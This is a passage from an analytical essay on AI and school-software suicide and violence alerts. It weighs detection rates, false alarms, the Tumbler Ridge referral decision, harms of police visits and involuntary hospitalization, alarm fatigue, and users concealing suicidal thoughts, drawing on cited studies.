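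Recognizing the risk often wasn't enough, either. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning didn't identify the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but didn't plan every step the criteria called for, and 14% when it identified the risk and planned every step. Under laws like New York's, which spell out detection and a notice but little else, a chatbot could detect the danger, show the notice and still handle the rest of the conversation badly.

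Mock and colleagues simulated all the teenagers, and no real teenager checked whether they sounded right. The grading model matched the majority view of clinicians on 91% of sampled judgments, but most of those judgments were about whether a criterion applied at all. The study also tested the models through developers' interfaces, without the separate alert systems that companies add to their own apps, so a company's full product might miss less than the models alone.

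Clinicians face the same problem with people who never mention suicide. In a meta-analysis, McHugh and colleagues treated the expression of suicidal thoughts as a test for later suicide and found a pooled sensitivity of 41%, which means that about three in five of the people who died by suicide had not expressed such thoughts when clinicians or researchers assessed them. Sensitivity was 46% among current and former psychiatric patients and 22% in other settings, such as primary care.

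Some of these people hid their suicidal thoughts. Others may not have had any yet, because the assessment could come long before the death. A chatbot that talks to someone every night has more chances to hear about them than a doctor who asks once, so its sensitivity could be higher than 41%. But if the law requires action when a user "expresses" suicidal ideation, even a detector that recognizes every expression will miss users who never express it.

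### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's detector fired in the Tumbler Ridge case, but the company did not pass the alert to the police. 1News (2026) reported that OpenAI's software had flagged the future attacker's account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities." According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, some of the employees who reviewed the account wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm critical of OpenAI, but OpenAI itself confirmed that staff had considered a referral, as CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports.

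OpenAI judged that the account fell short of its "imminent and credible" threshold. It told the Globe and Mail that it kept the threshold high because referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. The company was trying to avoid the harm of false alarms, and in this case it did not report a real danger.

OpenAI banned the account, but the attacker used a second one. The company told the Canadian government that it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public, even though it has a system for catching banned users who return. A ban without a referral may therefore make a dangerous person harder to watch.

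Whether the decision in June was a miss depends on the time horizon. The shooting, in which eight people died, came about eight months later. The reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent, if "imminent" means within days, but they were wrong if the question was whether this person would ever attack anyone. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one phone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). That is possible, but nobody knows what officers would have found or done in June.

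OpenAI has since adopted more flexible criteria, which allow for the possibility that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. Mental health and behavioral experts help with hard cases. OpenAI says that if it found the June 2025 account today, it would refer the account to the police. It also promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact and committed to periodically checking the thresholds its software uses.

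The new criteria would have caught the one well-known case. It is unclear how many false alarms they would cause, because the letter doesn't include how many other accounts the company had banned for similar messages, or how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone. If there were a thousand such accounts and one attacker, the criteria could send the police to many harmless people.

In July 2026 OpenAI also began alerting parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violent threats or acts (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). OpenAI says the alerts are designed to be narrow and aren't intended for fictional writing, gaming or general anger. That should prevent many false alarms, but it could also exclude messages like the attacker's, which described scenarios of gun violence that can look a lot like fiction.

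Canadian law hasn't changed yet, but the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. The bill would create a new regulator and, as DLA Piper (2026) explains, impose crisis intervention requirements on chatbot services. These would cover self-harm, suicide and violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work needed*, 2026), which makes the bill broader than New York's law.

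The minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a House of Commons committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that the committee would consider amendments in the new year. The law professor Michael Geist objects in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations, so Canadians may not learn how it works in practice until well after it passes.

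### What silence tells a parent

A parent who has turned on alerts and never received one may conclude that the child is fine. This false reassurance can make a weak alert system worse than no system at all.

How much the absence of an alert should reassure a parent depends on the system's sensitivity. Suppose a father thinks there is a 5% chance that his withdrawn daughter is in danger and telling ChatGPT about it. If the system catches 90% of such cases, a month without an alert should lower his estimate to about 0.5%. If it catches 10%, his estimate should fall only to about 4.5%. He can't tell which applies because OpenAI doesn't publish the figure. The absence of an alert could also mean that she uses a different chatbot or has a second account registered to an adult.

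Suppose that parents without alerts notice 40% of crises, and that parents with alerts watch a little less closely and notice 30%. If the alerts catch 10% of crises, independently of what the parents notice, the parents and alerts together catch 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37%, so the child is slightly less safe than without alerts. With these numbers, the alerts have to catch at least one crisis in seven to make up for the lost attention. A system that caught half would raise the total to 65%, and would be worth having even though it made parents less attentive.

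OpenAI tells parents on a help page that the alerts "are not real-time monitoring" and may not identify every concern. A parent who reads this has less reason to relax, but many parents will probably only see the switch that turns the alerts on.

Common Sense Media warns that ChatGPT for Teens could give parents "false confidence," but it tested accounts rather than parents and cites no study of how parents behave once they have alerts. SAFE-Teen didn't involve parents either. The closest evidence in the clinical literature is Teismann and colleagues' point that patients whom clinicians label low risk often get little help. But those clinicians have made an assessment, and a parent who has received no alert may react quite differently.

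## What false alarms do to the people flagged and to those who respond

An alert may worry a parent when their child has only written a short story. The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on the response, which could range from a gentle question to several days in a locked ward.

### Asking about suicide

Many doctors have worried that asking about suicide is dangerous. In one survey of 103 English general practitioners, a third believed that it could induce thoughts of self-harm. If they were right, even the mildest response to a false alarm could put someone at risk who wasn't before.

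The evidence suggests that asking people about suicide does not make them suicidal. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 papers on adolescents and adults, both in the general population and at high risk. None found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about them. In one of the larger studies, researchers gave 1,172 high-school students a questionnaire about suicide, asked another 1,170 no sensitive questions, and screened both groups two days later. The students who had answered the suicide questions were, if anything, less distressed than the others.

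*On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (DeCou and Schumann, 2017) pooled results from 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking people about suicide. *What's the harm in asking?* pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who weren't, and found no significant effect on suicidal behavior, self-harm or distress. A randomized trial in London, *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, reached a similar conclusion about primary care patients with signs of depression.

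Dazzi and colleagues also suggest that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts. This is less certain, because some of the studies they cite tested phone counseling or follow-up calls after a suicide attempt. People in those studies may have improved because they got help, not because someone asked them about suicide.

Some people may also get worse even when the average change is zero. One study in the review followed 63 women with borderline personality disorder who had previously attempted suicide. Their suicidal feelings rose during 16.4% of 764 assessment sessions and fell during 17.5%. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a published reply to the review, objects that researchers can never rule out that a participant will die by suicide after answering such questions. That is true, but it is also possible that someone will die because nobody asked.

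A chatbot's trigger may fire many times for the same user, so the effect of repeated questions also matters. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* summarizes a 2026 study by Hennefield and colleagues, who screened 192 children with an average age of ten for a year. They asked the 124 children with a history of suicidal thoughts every week and the other 68 every month. Children who answered more surveys were not significantly more likely to report suicidal thoughts. Among the children asked monthly, the odds of a positive answer rose slightly over time, but this could be chance (p = 0.067). The study had no comparison group of children who weren't asked.

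Some software already checks with the user before acting on a flag. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a chatbot for students that tells the user it is concerned about serious harm and adds, "did I get that right?" If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours to check, so a student flagged by mistake has to tap once and loses some privacy. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot suggests a hotline, helps write a safety plan and notifies school staff.

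None of these reviews tested a crisis-line notice that software displays during a conversation. A notice that comes with a good answer probably does little more harm than a question, but one that replaces the answer might do more because the user also loses the conversation.

### Alerts to schools and families

American schools have for years used software that reads what students write and alerts adults. Gaggle Safety Management, one of the largest vendors, monitors about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 school districts, according to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). Its software scans school accounts and devices around the clock and sends possible signs of self-harm, violence or bullying to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem might be serious. In an emergency, the reviewers phone school officials, and if nobody answers, they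 may ask the police to check on the student.

The vendors don't publish their false alarm rates, but the Associated Press obtained data from the Lawrence, Kansas, school district through a public records request. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*).

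A PPV of about one-third is much higher than the formula gives for a trigger that looks only for suicidal intent in a general population. Gaggle's reviewers had already removed some false alarms. The alerts also covered drug use, violence and other problems that are more common than suicidal intent, and an alert counted as correct if it wasn't a "nonissue," which is a much easier standard to meet than "in danger." So the Lawrence figure doesn't show that an automatic suicide alert to parents would be right a third of the time.

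Many of the false alarms seem to have led to little more than an awkward meeting. In Vancouver, Washington, student Bryn Foster had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. She was glad the school was careful but thought it could be "a bit much." A counselor at another Vancouver school told Bryan and Lurye that alerts let her meet students she didn't know. Her view is plausible, though the students might describe the meetings differently.

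In Lawrence, students in a photography class were called in because Gaggle had flagged their photos for nudity. The software had already deleted the photos from their school accounts, so only students with copies elsewhere could show that the alarm was false. The district later adjusted the settings.

These errors are also more common at some schools than others. In one year, the software flagged about 2,200 Vancouver students, or 10% of the district. At Bryn's arts school, it flagged about one in four. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in distress, but students who write fiction and poetry on school laptops also produce far more dark material that the software can wrongly flag.

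The greater harm comes from what an alert reveals about a student besides the danger. Bryan and Lurye found that screenshots from Vancouver had potentially outed at least six students to school officials because the students had written about being gay or transgender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023.

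The alert in Durham may well have been a true positive. A teenager can be in real danger partly because of her parents, and correctly alerting them could make the danger worse. Counting only false positives therefore understates the harm of alerting a family. This applies to California's optional parental alerts and even more to China's duty, which covers adults, whose emergency contact may be a spouse they fear.

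Every alert also creates a record that could be leaked. Vancouver's schools accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents with the names still on them, because anyone with a link could open Gaggle's screenshots without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then so that emergency contacts can respond quickly at night. That is reasonable in a real emergency, but it needlessly risks the privacy of a student flagged for an essay about consent.

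### Cases where alerts helped

Alerts have also led to help that students might not have received otherwise. A Vancouver counselor said families often don't know their child is struggling, and that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of the cases the counselor receives. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who was possibly being trafficked used Gaggle to reach staff, knowing they would read the messages. Officials in Lawrence say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

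Vendors make much larger claims. Gaggle says it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF, a digital rights group, considers that figure shaky because Gaggle designed the measure itself. GoGuardian claims that youth suicide rates are 26% lower in counties that use its software, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. But those counties may differ from others in wealth, number of counselors, or how seriously they take suicide.

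GoGuardian also points to Neosho, Missouri, where student suicides fell from an average of two a year to none. Even if the true rate had stayed at two a year, about 14% of years would have no suicides by chance. Several such years in a row would be better evidence, though other changes in the district could still explain them.

There is no independent evidence that monitoring reduces suicide. In 2023, RAND, a research institute, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Its researchers said in TIME that studies had not examined how many at-risk students the software missed, how schools and police responded to alerts, or what happened to the students afterwards. Vancouver's latest three-year monitoring contract cost $328,036, about the cost of one more counselor, according to Bryan and Lurye. A district with too few counselors could easily gain more from hiring another than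 from sending extra alerts to those it has.

Students in Lawrence sued over the monitoring, and the district stopped using Gaggle in the summer of 2025. It switched to a seemingly similar product (The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle*, 2025). A federal judge later ordered the district to pay the students' attorney fees because it had not answered their records requests in time (Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*). Records requests are one of the few ways outsiders can learn how often these alerts are wrong.

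### Police visits and arrests

False alarms do much more harm when they reach the police. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made a racist joke about killing Mexicans in a chat on her school account, after friends had teased her about her tan. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. According to Lurye, the girl's mother says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

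Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment." A rival, Lightspeed Systems, says its software helps schools be "proactive rather than punitive." But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence against them to the police. Under such a law, a school may have to call the police even if the vendor intended its alert as an early warning.

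The Tennessee case concerned violence, whereas officers who go to a suicidal person's home are supposed to help. But the police often have to make these visits because nobody else is available. According to The Pitch, school districts often rely on local officers to check on students when an alert arrives after hours. There seem to be no published figures on how many of these visits were unnecessary or went badly, so the known cases show how serious the harm can be but not how often mistakes cause harm.

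Crisis line counselors may also send emergency services to a caller they believe is at imminent risk, even if the caller objects. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) found that counselors did so without the caller's collaboration in about a quarter of imminent-risk calls. The share of all calls is far lower, because most callers are not at imminent risk.

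A crisis-line notice can lead to a police visit only if the user calls and a counselor judges the danger to be imminent. A novelist flagged by mistake can avoid that risk by ignoring the notice. When a chatbot company contacts the police itself, neither check applies, although the company's own reviewers may provide another.

### Involuntary hospitalization

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts. These took place under the Baker Act, a state law that allows mental health evaluations against a person's will. Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such an examination as traumatic and damaging. Nobody has published how many of the 72 hospitalizations involved a child in real danger, or how the children fared afterwards.

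It is hard to find out whether hospitalization helps, because doctors usually admit the patients who seem most ill. If more of the admitted patients later die, their illness could be the reason. Random assignment would solve this problem, but it would be unethical to confine people at random.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, the police can take a person to an emergency department when someone reports that the person may be dangerous because of mental illness. A physician there decides whether to hospitalize the patient for up to five days. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) found that this decision depends partly on chance, because patients generally see whichever physician is free next. Physicians at the 5th percentile of admission rates admitted 64% of the patients they evaluated, compared with 93% for those at the 95th percentile.

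Suppose two physicians work the same shift and each sees 100 similar patients. One admits 64 and the other admits 93. Some patients are so ill that both would admit them, and some are so well that both would release them. The results can differ only because of the 29 patients in between, so if the stricter physician's 100 patients later have more deaths, the extra deaths must come from hospitalizing those 29. The effect of hospitalization on them is

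effect = (difference in the share who die) ÷ (difference in the share hospitalized)

If the death rate were 0.29 percentage points higher among the stricter physician's patients, the effect would be 0.29% ÷ 29%, or one percentage point. Emanuel and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this calculation to 16,630 first-time evaluations by 424 physicians between 2014 and 2023. They compared patients only with others who came to the same hospital at a similar time, and measured each physician's strictness from that physician's other cases.

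For these borderline patients, hospitalization nearly doubled both of the risks that it was supposed to reduce.

| Within three months of the evaluation | If released | If hospitalized |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or drug overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Hospitalizing 100 borderline patients would therefore cause about one more death and lead to violent-crime charges against two or three more people. If released, about 99 of the 100 would not die by suicide or overdose within three months, so nearly all of them are false positives if the aim is to predict such deaths in that period.

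Hospitalization also seems to have disrupted patients' lives. Their earnings fell by $1,128 in the following quarter, or about 19% of what employed patients had earned before, and more of them used homeless shelters. They were no more likely to receive outpatient care afterwards. Emanuel and colleagues think lost work and housing may explain part of the harm, but they couldn't test some other explanations, such as the stress of being around other very ill patients.

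### Whom the hospital results cover

The results apply only to patients whom some physicians would hospitalize and others would release, about 43% of those evaluated. Hospitalization might save many of the patients whom every physician would admit. The study also excluded children, people aged 65 or over, and anyone with an earlier evaluation. The 72 hospitalizations in Polk County involved a school program, so the study can't show whether they did harm.

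Allegheny County also admits 78% of the people it evaluates, an unusually large share. Its borderline patients may therefore be less ill than those in a county that admits half, where hospitalization could do more good. Emanuel and colleagues warn in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”* that it would be wrong to conclude that all involuntary hospitalizations do more harm than good, though they do conclude that the county overuses them.

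In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer Freddie deBoer doubts the study's two main assumptions, that patients are randomly assigned to physicians and that physicians affect what happens later only by deciding whether to hospitalize.

The data give some support for random assignment. Patients' recorded traits, such as age, sex and criminal history, did not predict whether they saw a strict or a lenient physician (p = 0.25), though physicians could still have chosen patients by unrecorded traits. The other assumption is harder to defend because no test can confirm it. A different team treats patients once they are in the hospital, which makes the assumption more plausible. But a lenient physician might also be better at calming people down or finding them a good clinic. Some of the harm attributed to hospitalization would then come from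 not getting that help.

The study also estimated the effect of an evaluation alone, which is closer to what happens after a false alarm that a doctor catches. This comparison relied on county staff, who also differ in how strictly they decide whether to send someone to the hospital after a relative or friend calls. The estimates showed no significant effect on later deaths or violent-crime charges, but they leaned toward harm and were extremely imprecise. These data are consistent with either no harm or considerable harm from being taken to an emergency department by police and then released.

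The study's results matter for setting thresholds because the formula for choosing a threshold assumes that acting on a true alarm does some good. If hospitalization makes borderline patients more likely to die, a higher PPV doesn't justify hospitalizing them. Making a detector more sensitive would also tend to add borderline cases, since it already catches people in obvious danger. An emergency physician would still have to approve each admission, but Emanuel and colleagues note that physicians often feel pressure from families and the community to admit people.

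According to Psychiatry at the Margins' *Asking better questions about involuntary psychiatric care*, involuntary hospitalization helps many patients, but some describe it as the most traumatic experience of their lives and come to distrust mental health care. That distrust could make them less willing to disclose suicidal thoughts the next time.

A high-risk label can harm patients even if they are never hospitalized against their will. Teismann and colleagues describe clinics that postpone trauma treatment for high-risk patients, restrict their movements or refuse them some services. In one meta-analysis they cite, about 95% of high-risk patients did not die by suicide during an average follow-up of about five years. Some of them may have lost treatment that would have made them safer.

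### Alarm fatigue

False alarms can also cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or weakly to alarms after many have proved false. A nurse who has silenced the same monitor forty times in a shift may respond more slowly to the next alarm, even if the patient's heart has stopped.

A more sensitive detector can be less useful if the extra false alarms make counselors respond promptly to a smaller share of alerts. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 crises and raises 400 false alarms, and counselors respond promptly to 90% of its alerts. They reach 72 people in time. The operator then lowers the threshold, so the detector catches 90 crises but raises 1,500 false alarms. If counselors now respond promptly to only 70% of alerts, they reach 63 people, nine fewer. In this example, the lower threshold helps only if counselors respond promptly to more than 80% of alerts.

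Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. In those studies, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts.

A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are fatigued. If 90% of alerts are irrelevant, a careful doctor should override about 90% of them. Fatigue is a problem when doctors also start to override the alerts that matter, or stop reading alerts. Counting overrides isn't enough to tell this apart from good judgment.

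### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study automation distinguish two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on with other work when it doesn't. A school counselor complies when she calls a student in after an alert, and relies on the system when she spends an afternoon on college applications because no alert has arrived.

In theory, false alarms weaken compliance, which is people's readiness to act on an alert, and misses weaken reliance, which is their willingness to assume nothing is wrong when there is no alert. A counselor who has followed up on twenty essays flagged by mistake would be slower to follow up on the next one, while a counselor whose software missed a suicidal student would start checking on students herself.

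In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an automated aid. An aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance, the students' willingness to assume all was well when the aid was silent. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, their willingness to respond when it gave an alert, and led to worse overall performance than the miss-prone aid. False alarms are hard to overlook, so perhaps they make people doubt the whole system.

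The results may not fully apply to suicide alerts. People in a laboratory can usually find out whether an alarm was right, but a father whose daughter says she is fine can't tell whether the alert was wrong or she is hiding something. He might mistake a true alarm for a false one and take the next alert less seriously.

Responders to suicide alerts also see far more false alarms than misses. A counselor learns of a false alarm the same day but may never learn of a student the software missed. Her compliance could therefore fall while her reliance stays high, so that she hesitates over alerts but is still reassured when there are none. That would be worse than the result in the experiment, where false alarms also made people less willing to trust the absence of an alert.

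### Parents, reviewers and crisis lines

No published study seems to measure compliance or reliance among parents, company reviewers or crisis lines that deal with AI-generated alerts. The closest evidence is a British survey of professionals, *The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces*, which covers systems such as cameras that alert staff when someone may be about to jump. Of the 69 technologies that respondents had installed or planned, 55 were meant to prompt a human response.

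False alarms seemed quite common, and an animal or a leaf could set off some systems. The study suggests false alarms may make staff more likely to miss an alert or react too slowly, but it didn't measure this effect. One respondent thought organizing the response was harder than installing the cameras, and asked, "who responds when they send an alert?"

The risk of fatigue probably differs a lot between responders. A parent might receive only one or two alerts in a year, so the research on people who handle dozens a day may not apply. A single false alarm could still make a lasting impression, especially if it led to a row at home. The school counselor in Vancouver received three or four alerts a month, which seems manageable, but the schools in Owasso, Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 in a school year, 281 of them about suicide.

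Company reviewers probably face the greatest risk of fatigue, because they may see more alerts in a day than a counselor sees in a year. No operator seems to have published how often its reviewers dismiss a true alarm, or whether they do so more often late in a shift. The Tumbler Ridge case doesn't look like fatigue, since some of OpenAI's reviewers took the account seriously and wanted to contact the police.

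Crisis lines are better protected from false alarms for now, because a chatbot shows the user a number and the line's staff hear about it only if the user gets in touch. Millions of needless notices would add little to their work unless many people who weren't in danger called. If chatbot operators instead began contacting crisis lines directly about flagged users, counselors would have to sort through the false alarms while people who had chosen to call waited.

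## Concealment: when people stop telling

A detector can only flag what people reveal, so a trigger can also fail because they stop revealing it. Concealment means withholding a thought or fact because of what disclosing it would set off. (People can also disclose in coded words, which is evasion.) The argument that mandated triggers cause concealment has four premises:

1. People know, or at least believe, that the trigger exists.
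2. They fear what it sets off, such as a police visit or a stay in a locked ward.
3. They are able to withhold what would set it off.
4. The people who withhold include people at risk.

The fourth premise matters most because if only novelists stopped mentioning suicide to a chatbot, they would lose a writing tool, but nobody in danger would go unnoticed. Even if all four premises are true, they don't show how many people fall silent. A trigger that silences one person in a hundred may still be well worth having.

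### How much silence cancels out a better detector

The share of at-risk people that a trigger reaches is

share reached = share who disclose × sensitivity

where sensitivity is the share of those disclosures that the detector flags. Suppose 1,000 users are at risk, 60% of them disclose it, and sensitivity is 0.80. The trigger reaches 480 people. If the operator raises sensitivity to 0.95 and people keep disclosing as before, it reaches 570. But if only 505 people now disclose, it reaches 480 again, and the better detector has gained nothing.

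The fall from 600 to 505 is about 16%. In general, a more sensitive detector reaches more people only if disclosure falls by less than

1 − (old sensitivity ÷ new sensitivity)

An operator that doubles sensitivity from 0.40 to 0.80 can lose up to half of all disclosures and still detect at least as many cases as before, but one that raises it from 0.95 to 0.99 can lose only about 4%.

Users seldom know how sensitive a detector is, so an unannounced update to its sensitivity might not change what they write. But operators often raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold, which causes more false alarms, and users notice those. Users probably care even more about what happens after an alarm. If an operator replaces a hotline notice with a call to the user's mother, sensitivity stays the same, so any drop in disclosure means the system reaches fewer people. To make up for that, the call has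 to help each person more than the notice did. If it helps twice as much, the change is worthwhile as long as disclosure falls by less than half.

The formula leaves out what people get from telling someone even when no trigger fires. A student who stops telling her counselor about suicidal thoughts also loses the counselor's sympathy and advice. Suppose this support is worth half as much as the action the trigger sets off. In the example, the total benefit before the change is 480 + (600 × 0.5) = 780 units. With a sensitivity of 0.95, it takes 538 disclosures to match that, so the operator can lose only about 10% of disclosures, instead of 16%, before the total benefit falls below its earlier level.

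### Do people know about the trigger?

People often don't know the reporting rules, which limits how many people the rules can deter. In the 1990s, some American states required clinics to give health departments the names of people who tested positive for HIV, and critics feared that this would scare people away from testing. CDC's *HIV Testing Among Populations at Risk for HIV Infection* describes a survey of 2,370 people in nine states, recruited mostly in gay bars, on the street and at clinics for sexually transmitted diseases. In the states that reported names, 60% of respondents didn't know whether their state did so, and only 19% knew that it did.

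But people can also be deterred by a rule they only suspect exists. A student interviewed for *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from telling a university counselor about suicidal thoughts, partly because they came from another state and weren't sure of the local reporting laws. Other people overestimate what a disclosure will trigger. Blanchard and Farber (2020) found in *It is never okay to talk about suicide* that therapy clients expected involuntary hospitalization even for mild suicidal thoughts. The first premise therefore requires only a belief, even a mistaken one.

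Chatbot users may learn about triggers faster than HIV patients did, because they see the result, such as a hotline number, as soon as a trigger fires. ChatGPT's optional Trusted Contact feature, introduced in May 2026, can also alert a person the user has chosen. When a user of the feature talks about suicide, ChatGPT warns that it may notify the contact, according to MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). The warning is fair to the user, but it also lets them take back what they said before a reviewer decides whether to send the alert.

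### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

Many people hide suicidal thoughts, and fear of the consequences is only one of their reasons. Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, asked 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had ever had suicidal thoughts whether they had denied or concealed them from a clinician. The share who said they had ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. Of those, 35.6% gave a negative internal experience as a reason, the most common type. The countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that American police and hospitals are to blame for the high American figure.

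*Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* describes two online surveys of American adults, in which 37% to 38% of those who had been suicidal hadn't told their clinician. Among people who had hidden suicidality, depression, abuse or sexual assault, more than 70% gave embarrassment as a reason and more than half said they didn't want to be judged or lectured. The surveys pooled the reasons for all four topics, so fear of consequences might matter more for suicidality alone.

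Confidentiality seems to matter more to young people. *Non-disclosing youth* surveyed 513 young Australians who were seeing a mental health professional and had thought about suicide. Of these, 39% had never told the professional about their suicidal thoughts. The most common reason, which 26% of participants chose, was concern that the professional wouldn't keep it confidential. But 16% said the thoughts interfered with their lives less than other problems did, and 16% expected the thoughts to pass.

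Blanchard and Farber found the strongest evidence for the second premise, though in a small group. They asked 66 therapy clients to explain in short essays why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalization, while shame and embarrassment were secondary. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were smaller or easier to control. Blanchard acknowledges in a dissertation on the subject that the sample included too few men and members of minorities.

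These studies reach different conclusions about whether fear or shame matters more, perhaps because their participants and methods varied. A trigger can be blamed only for concealment caused by fear of its consequences. If 40% of at-risk people conceal their thoughts, and half of them do so because of the consequences, removing every consequence would raise disclosure from 60% to 80% at most.

Some people fear hospitalization because they have been hospitalized before. In *Investigating the impact of involuntary psychiatric hospitalization on youth*, Jones, Gius and colleagues interviewed young people who had been hospitalized involuntarily, some of whom kept suicidal feelings to themselves after that experience. Interviews like these can show how people come to hide such feelings, but not how many do.

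A larger survey had similar results. Psychiatric News (2024) reports that Alicia Lewis and colleagues questioned 814 adults who had been inpatients on a psychiatric ward. Those who felt the institution had allowed harm or ignored complaints were less likely to trust mental health providers afterwards, take part in follow-up care or enter a hospital voluntarily. The distrust could have come first, though, because people who already distrusted hospitals may have judged their stay more harshly.

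Earlier research is mixed. According to *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance*, one study found that people with a history of involuntary hospitalization were more likely to avoid outpatient treatment for fear of coercion. Several others found no link between coercion in the hospital and various later outcomes.

### Named and anonymous forms

To measure how much a trigger changes what people disclose, researchers have to compare answers given under different consequences, because asking people for their reasons can't show this. One such comparison comes from the US Army, where every soldier fills out a health questionnaire around the end of a deployment. The answers go into the soldier's medical record and can lead to a referral. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* reports that Christopher Warner and colleagues asked 2,500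 soldiers about to leave Iraq to also answer many of the same questions anonymously. About two-thirds (1,712) did.

On the official form, 1.2% of soldiers reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 4.7% on the anonymous one. If the anonymous answers were complete, the official form missed about three-quarters of the soldiers with suicidal thoughts, and no detector could have found them from their official answers.

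However, the two forms differed in more than the trigger. Soldiers worried about their careers and what their comrades would think, and many believed that a positive answer would delay their return home, though this was never official policy. The anonymous survey was also voluntary, so the soldiers who answered it may not have been typical.

A British study comes closer to isolating the effect of giving a name. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, gave questionnaires to 611 military personnel in Iraq. Every other questionnaire asked for a name, service number and address, and the rest were anonymous. The researchers promised everyone that they would refer nobody for care and that commanders would not see the answers, so neither form had a trigger.

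| Condition | Named form | Anonymous form |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts (US) | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (US) | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| Probable post-traumatic stress disorder (UK) | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Common mental disorders, such as anxiety (UK) | 18.1% | 22.9% |

The British personnel were almost three times as likely to report probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) on the anonymous form as on the named one, about the same ratio as the Americans for depression or PTSD. This suggests that much of the American gap might have existed even without referrals, because soldiers had to give their names. But the British figures for PTSD come from only 5 people on the named form and 15 on the anonymous one, and the gap in common mental disorders could easily be due to chance. The study also didn't measure suicidal thoughts.

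Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* mentions a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours later. Some of these thoughts may have passed, but the drop is large enough to suggest that many people would rather tell software than a person. They might therefore tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a doctor.

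The third premise is therefore fairly safe. People can withhold information, either entirely or in part. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, some patients admit to suicidal thoughts but falsely deny having a plan. This matters a great deal for Adam's Law, whose threshold is a credible and imminent threat, because a teenager who mentions the thoughts but hides the plan has withheld the information that would show the threat is imminent.

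### Who stays silent

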